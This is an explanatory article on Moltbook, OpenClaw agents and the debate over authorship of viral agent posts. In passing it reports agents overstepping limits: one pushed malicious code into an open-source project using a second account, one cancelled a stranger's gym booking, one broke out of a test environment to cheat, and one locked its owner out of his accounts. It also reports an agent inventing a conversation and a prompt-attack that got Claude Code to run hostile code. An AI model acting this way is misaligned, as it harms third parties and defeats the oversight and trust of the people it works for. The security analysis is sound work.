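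In August Anthropic reported similar success for auto mode, a setting in which its coding agent, Claude Code, works without asking permission for every step. An outside company had tried 720 prompt injections against three recent models, and none had worked. Willison said he would "love to believe" that Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. On 27 August he described an attack by Rehberger that got Claude Code to unpack an archive and then run code that loaded a malicious file from it. Rehberger said the attack worked 80 percent of the time. After a reader objected, Willison agreed that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed an attacker's instructions. The attack still ran hostile code on the user's machine, so it counts against auto mode as a general protection, though not against Anthropic's narrower result on prompt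 injection.

By then Willison had written about two reports of incidents caused by agents, and he did not call either one the Challenger disaster he had predicted. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases in which models under test took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created a second account to vouch for it. The institute knew of no real-world harm. Willison found the behavior unsurprising because the institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. On 10 August he quoted an OpenClaw agent that had found a hole in an Australian gym's booking system and cancelled a stranger's place on a waiting list to move its owner up.

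He and the hosts revisited some of their January predictions in late July, but he didn't assess this one in his post about the recording, *Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026). On 8 August he wrote that the prediction, which has a deadline of 31 December, still stood and that he "would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year". In his later posts on prompt injection and his short posts up to 3 November in *Notes* (Willison, 2026), he doesn't say that the disaster has happened, although his September newsletter had a section on "so many more accidental cyberattacks".

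## Skeptics, defenders and the question of who wrote the posts

Elon Musk went further than Karpathy or Willison. On Friday 30 January, Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency firm BitGo, reacted to Moltbook by writing "We're in the singularity", and Musk replied "Yeah." Fortune reported that Musk answered Karpathy on Saturday with "Just the very early stages of the singularity" and added that humans use "much less than a billionth of the power of our Sun". That was already true before Moltbook opened, and he gave no other reason for his claim.

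Skeptics made three criticisms, each of which needs different evidence. The first was that people had written or faked the famous posts. The second was that even the agents' own posts were puppetry, because people had set up the agents and told them how to behave. The third was that the site was dangerous regardless of who wrote the posts.

### Three screenshots

Harlan Stewart checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. In an X post that 9to5Mac quotes, he wrote that two were "linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps" and that the third showed "a post that doesn't exist".

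Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Evidence of agents plotting would have supported that warning, so he had little motive to debunk it. In The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, he said that AI scheming was "a real thing that we should care about" and could go further than anything seen so far. In an Associated Press story that Fortune ran, he said the site's content was probably a mixture of human and AI writing.

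A link to a marketer justifies suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the marketer wrote the post. One of the two agents was probably Eudaemon_0, whose call for encrypted messaging had alarmed Karpathy's followers. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander found that the agent's user had created the messaging app it favored. He took this as a case of "excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct human control. An agent that helps its owner build a messaging app will have many notes about messaging apps, and it might well recommend one without being told to.

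The third screenshot is just as hard to judge, since a post that nobody can find may have been invented or deleted. Stewart chose the three because they had gone viral, so they are weak evidence about the hundreds of thousands of posts that hardly anyone read.

### Judging authorship by the clock

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, a preprint dated 12 February 2026, Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to determine who wrote the posts across the whole site. The method relies on OpenClaw's heartbeat timer. If the timer alone prompts an agent to post, its posts should be fairly evenly spaced. An owner who requests a post will do so at irregular times and disrupt that spacing.

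Li measured how evenly each account spaced its posts using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Perfectly even posting scores 0, and posting at random moments scores about 1. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this measure and 54.8 percent were human-influenced, with the rest in between.

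Li then searched for the earliest post on each of six themes that had gone viral. The first accounts to write about consciousness, cryptocurrency and Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion, all posted at irregular intervals. The first to post an anti-human manifesto scored 0.881, in the middle band. Li could not use timing to classify the first accounts to write about secret languages or to use the phrase "my human", which Moltbook's instructions had suggested.

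The abstract nevertheless puts the number of themes that began with irregular accounts at four. Li includes the anti-human posts because their share of all posts fell from 0.43 percent to 0.06 percent after Moltbook went offline in early February and restarted. Complex quotes a more cautious version of the result, which matches the timing data: three themes began with irregular accounts, one was mixed and two were unclassified.

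Li also stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li could use timing to classify only four of the six accounts that started themes. If 15.3 percent of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random will include no autonomous ones about half the time.

The bigger difficulty is that timing can mislead in both directions. The heartbeat wakes an agent but doesn't make it post, and an agent that posts on a random half of its visits will score about 0.7, too high to count as autonomous. The shutdown, which Li says lasted 44 hours, could push a perfectly regular agent over the upper limit. With twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours, it would score above 1.4 and count as human-influenced, unless the calculation left out the long gap. In the other direction, an owner can add "post about consciousness" to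 an agent's standing tasks, and the agent will do so on schedule. Regular spacing shows that software triggered the posts, but not who chose the subject.

Li had no set of posts whose authorship was already known, so the shutdown was the main check on the method. Moltbook had reset every agent's key, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, against 36.9 percent overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first. But elsewhere in the paper, the autonomous share jumps to 47.9 percent in the days after the restart, which Li attributes to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before their human operators did. Both figures may be right, since they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other. Since either outcome could count as a success, the check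 does little to support the method. The shutdown's start and end times in the paper's methods section are also about 68 hours apart, not 44.

The fall in anti-human posts has a similar problem. Posts using the phrase "my human" fell almost fourfold after the restart, which Li attributes to a disruption of Moltbook's topic suggestions, not to missing owners. If Li is right, other themes could also have declined without any change in what owners were doing.

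Li's evidence about spam is stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of all comments in the first part of the data, and posted nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which is unlikely to happen by chance if the agents were independent. But the spam came several days after the weekend that made Moltbook famous, so it doesn't explain the posts that Musk and Karpathy had seen.

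Like the ratio of 88 accounts to each owner, Li's results make heavy human involvement likely. They can't show who wrote any particular post.

### Puppetry and theater

Will Douglas Heaven's article for *MIT Technology Review*, "Moltbook was peak AI theater", came out on 6 February, according to Art of the Prank's *Am I hallucinating?*, which reposted part of it. Heaven accepted that people posing as bots had written many of the viral comments, but his main argument was that even the bots' own posts were "more puppetry than autonomy", because people were directing them (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *On Moltbook*). He quoted Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agents for businesses, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

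Greyling's statement is too strong, since an agent running on its heartbeat could publish a reply while its owner was asleep. Heaven's puppet comparison is a fairer description of where the agents' aims came from, but it fits an agent told to start a religion better than one told to look around and join in, which has to find its own subject.

Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) went further in *Moltbook Is Pure "AI" Hype*. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, also wrote *The AI Con*, a book against AI hype. With Decca Muldowney, they argue that an agent is a language model that people have connected to other programs, which is neither new nor a sign of a mind. Developers train these models on a great deal of conversation, including Reddit, so the models produce text that looks like Reddit replies when given text that looks like a Reddit thread. The three writers call the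 result "at best interactive fiction" and say readers see emergence in it because they expect to. They compare this with research in which AI models seemed to show emergent abilities only because of the metric the researchers had chosen.

Dhruv Batra made a similar point when he spoke to Fortune (2026) on 3 February. He compared the excitement to a 2017 panic over Facebook chatbots that had supposedly invented a secret language. Models now learn from stories like that one, and he described the Moltbook posts as "an echo of an echo of an echo".

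This explains well why the agents sounded as they did. It would still hold if agents had written every word on Moltbook, so it is a deeper objection than Stewart's. But it is mostly about what the posts say, and the agents also did things. The agent that described controlling its owner's phone may have picked up its chatty style from Reddit, but whether it really opened TikTok on the phone is a separate question. Muldowney and colleagues don't allow for that difference when they write that "Everything about Moltbook is hype".

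Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in San Francisco on 3 February that "Moltbook maybe (is a passing fad) but OpenClaw is not," according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman dismisses Moltbook as likely fad* (2026). He thought software that could write code and operate a computer was here to stay. He was not neutral, since OpenAI sold its own coding agent and hired OpenClaw's creator less than two weeks later. Mike Krieger, who leads Anthropic Labs, said at the same event that most people weren't ready to give AI full autonomy over their computers.

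Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wasn't impressed either. When someone asked him about Moltbook on Instagram, he said it didn't much interest him, according to Gizmodo's report on Meta's purchase of the site about a month later.

By July Altman, like Musk, was using the word "singularity", though not about Moltbook. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said in a podcast interview quoted by Fortune (2026). The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. In reply to a post about this and other advances, Musk agreed that the singularity had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed with both men in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, writing that AI had advanced a lot in some kinds of intelligence and much less in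 others. He doubted that there would ever be a single moment that could be called the singularity.

### Dangerous whoever was writing

Marcus was less dismissive of Moltbook than his reputation as a critic of language models might suggest. He called it "one of the wildest experiments in AI history". His complaint on the first weekend was about safety, and it didn't depend on who had written the posts.

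In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, Marcus compared OpenClaw to AutoGPT, a 2023 program that let GPT-4 pursue a goal over many steps with internet access. He had warned the US Senate in May 2023 that such systems could have drastic security consequences. AutoGPT never caused much harm because it barely worked. It got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up large bills, and most people had forgotten it by the end of 2023. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel told Marcus that OpenClaw was "basically just AutoGPT with more access and worse consequences".

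Hamiel explained that OpenClaw acts as its user. An operating system normally keeps one application away from another's data, and a browser stops one website from reading what another has stored. Neither barrier does much against a program that has the user's passwords and permissions. Through prompt injection, a stranger's post can make the program use those permissions. Willison's lethal trifecta describes the same danger.

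Marcus advised against using OpenClaw at all for anyone who cares about their device's security or their privacy. He also advised against typing a password on a friend's computer with OpenClaw installed. His advice was stricter than what Karpathy and Willison did themselves, since both ran the software with precautions.

Marcus wrongly expected OpenClaw to last only slightly longer than AutoGPT, but its survival strengthens his warning. People gave up on AutoGPT because it failed at ordinary tasks, whereas OpenClaw was useful enough that they kept connecting it to their email. If people were also secretly posting on Moltbook, the danger would be greater, because an attacker could plant malicious text without using an agent.

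### Alexander's test and Mowshowitz's defense

Alexander tried the site with his own agent before judging it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, from 30 January, he reported that the agent's comments were much like the others on the site and that new comments were arriving too quickly for people to have written them all. He assumed that some owners let their agents post about anything while others supplied the exact text, and he warned that any especially interesting post might have started with a human. This is a good answer to anyone who thought the whole site was fake, but his warning supports Stewart's point about the famous posts.

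In his second article, he proposed judging whether the posts were real by whether they had real causes and real effects, without first deciding whether AI is conscious. An agent's complaint that its owner has it working on an annoying cryptocurrency site would have a real cause if the site existed and the agent complained more when the code had more bugs. A Moltbook religion's ban on using tools on the Sabbath would have a real effect if its followers stopped working for their owners one day a week.

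The test is a partial answer to the "interactive fiction" charge. Alexander points out that a chatbot playing a helpful assistant still gives you a working pasta recipe. If agents only pretended to dread losing their memories but built better memory software as a result, it would hardly matter that they were pretending.

Most of the posts Alexander examined did poorly on the test. In one, an agent thanked another for a tip and said that it "used to spend weeks" debating software design. Alexander first thought this was a good example of a real effect, then remembered that these agents had existed for only a few weeks and that no AI could think about design for that long. An agent called Emma was harder to judge. Its memory from the previous year looked invented because OpenClaw was so new, but Alexander then found an eight-month-old Reddit comment by a human about an assistant of that name.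 The event had apparently happened, but he couldn't tell whether the agent had some record of it or its owner had suggested the post.

Alexander's verdict was "not too real yet". The agents were good at founding religions and political movements but rarely kept them going. He linked this to the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person four hours. He suspected that people had helped with the few projects that lasted longer. Like Li, he doubted the owner who said that his agent had started Crustafarianism "while I slept".

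He also searched X for the prompts that owners had used and found only four people or agents willing to discuss them. Most of the prompts amounted to "go viral" or "be crazy". The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the posts were partly puppetry, in that owners asked for attention but left the method to the models.

This puts Alexander close to the skeptics about Moltbook as it was that weekend, but for a different reason. He thought the agents failed because they couldn't yet stick to a plan, and he expected that to change as models improved. Muldowney and colleagues would still consider the posts synthetic text even if the agents could follow longer plans.

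Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defended the site more firmly. He argued that most of what happened on Moltbook was real, even though any given viral post might not be. People share the most shocking posts, which gives owners and marketers a reason to fake them, so widely shared posts are more likely to be fake. On this view, even if Stewart was right about all three screenshots, that would cast little doubt on the rest of the site.

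Mowshowitz wrote at length about an agent called sam_altman. Its owner said that he had told it to "save the environment", and that it had spammed the forum with demands for shorter comments and locked him out of his accounts until a friend unplugged it. Alexander didn't believe the story. Mowshowitz guessed that it had started as a joke and got out of hand, but added that the same thing could have happened by accident, and at some point would. That prediction may be right, but it is about agents in general and is little evidence of how much of Moltbook was real. Mowshowitz never counted how many posts were real. He also quoted an owner whose agent had described a conversation with its human that never took place, so a post can be false even if a model wrote it without human help.

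Neither Mowshowitz nor Alexander disputed the security criticism. Mowshowitz told readers that they could connect an agent to Moltbook or give it private information, but must never do both. Both writers still welcomed the site as an early warning, because people could watch agents misbehave while the agents were easy to switch off. Mowshowitz expected nearly all the damage to fall on owners who had chosen to take the risk. Less than two weeks later, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had not chosen to take it.
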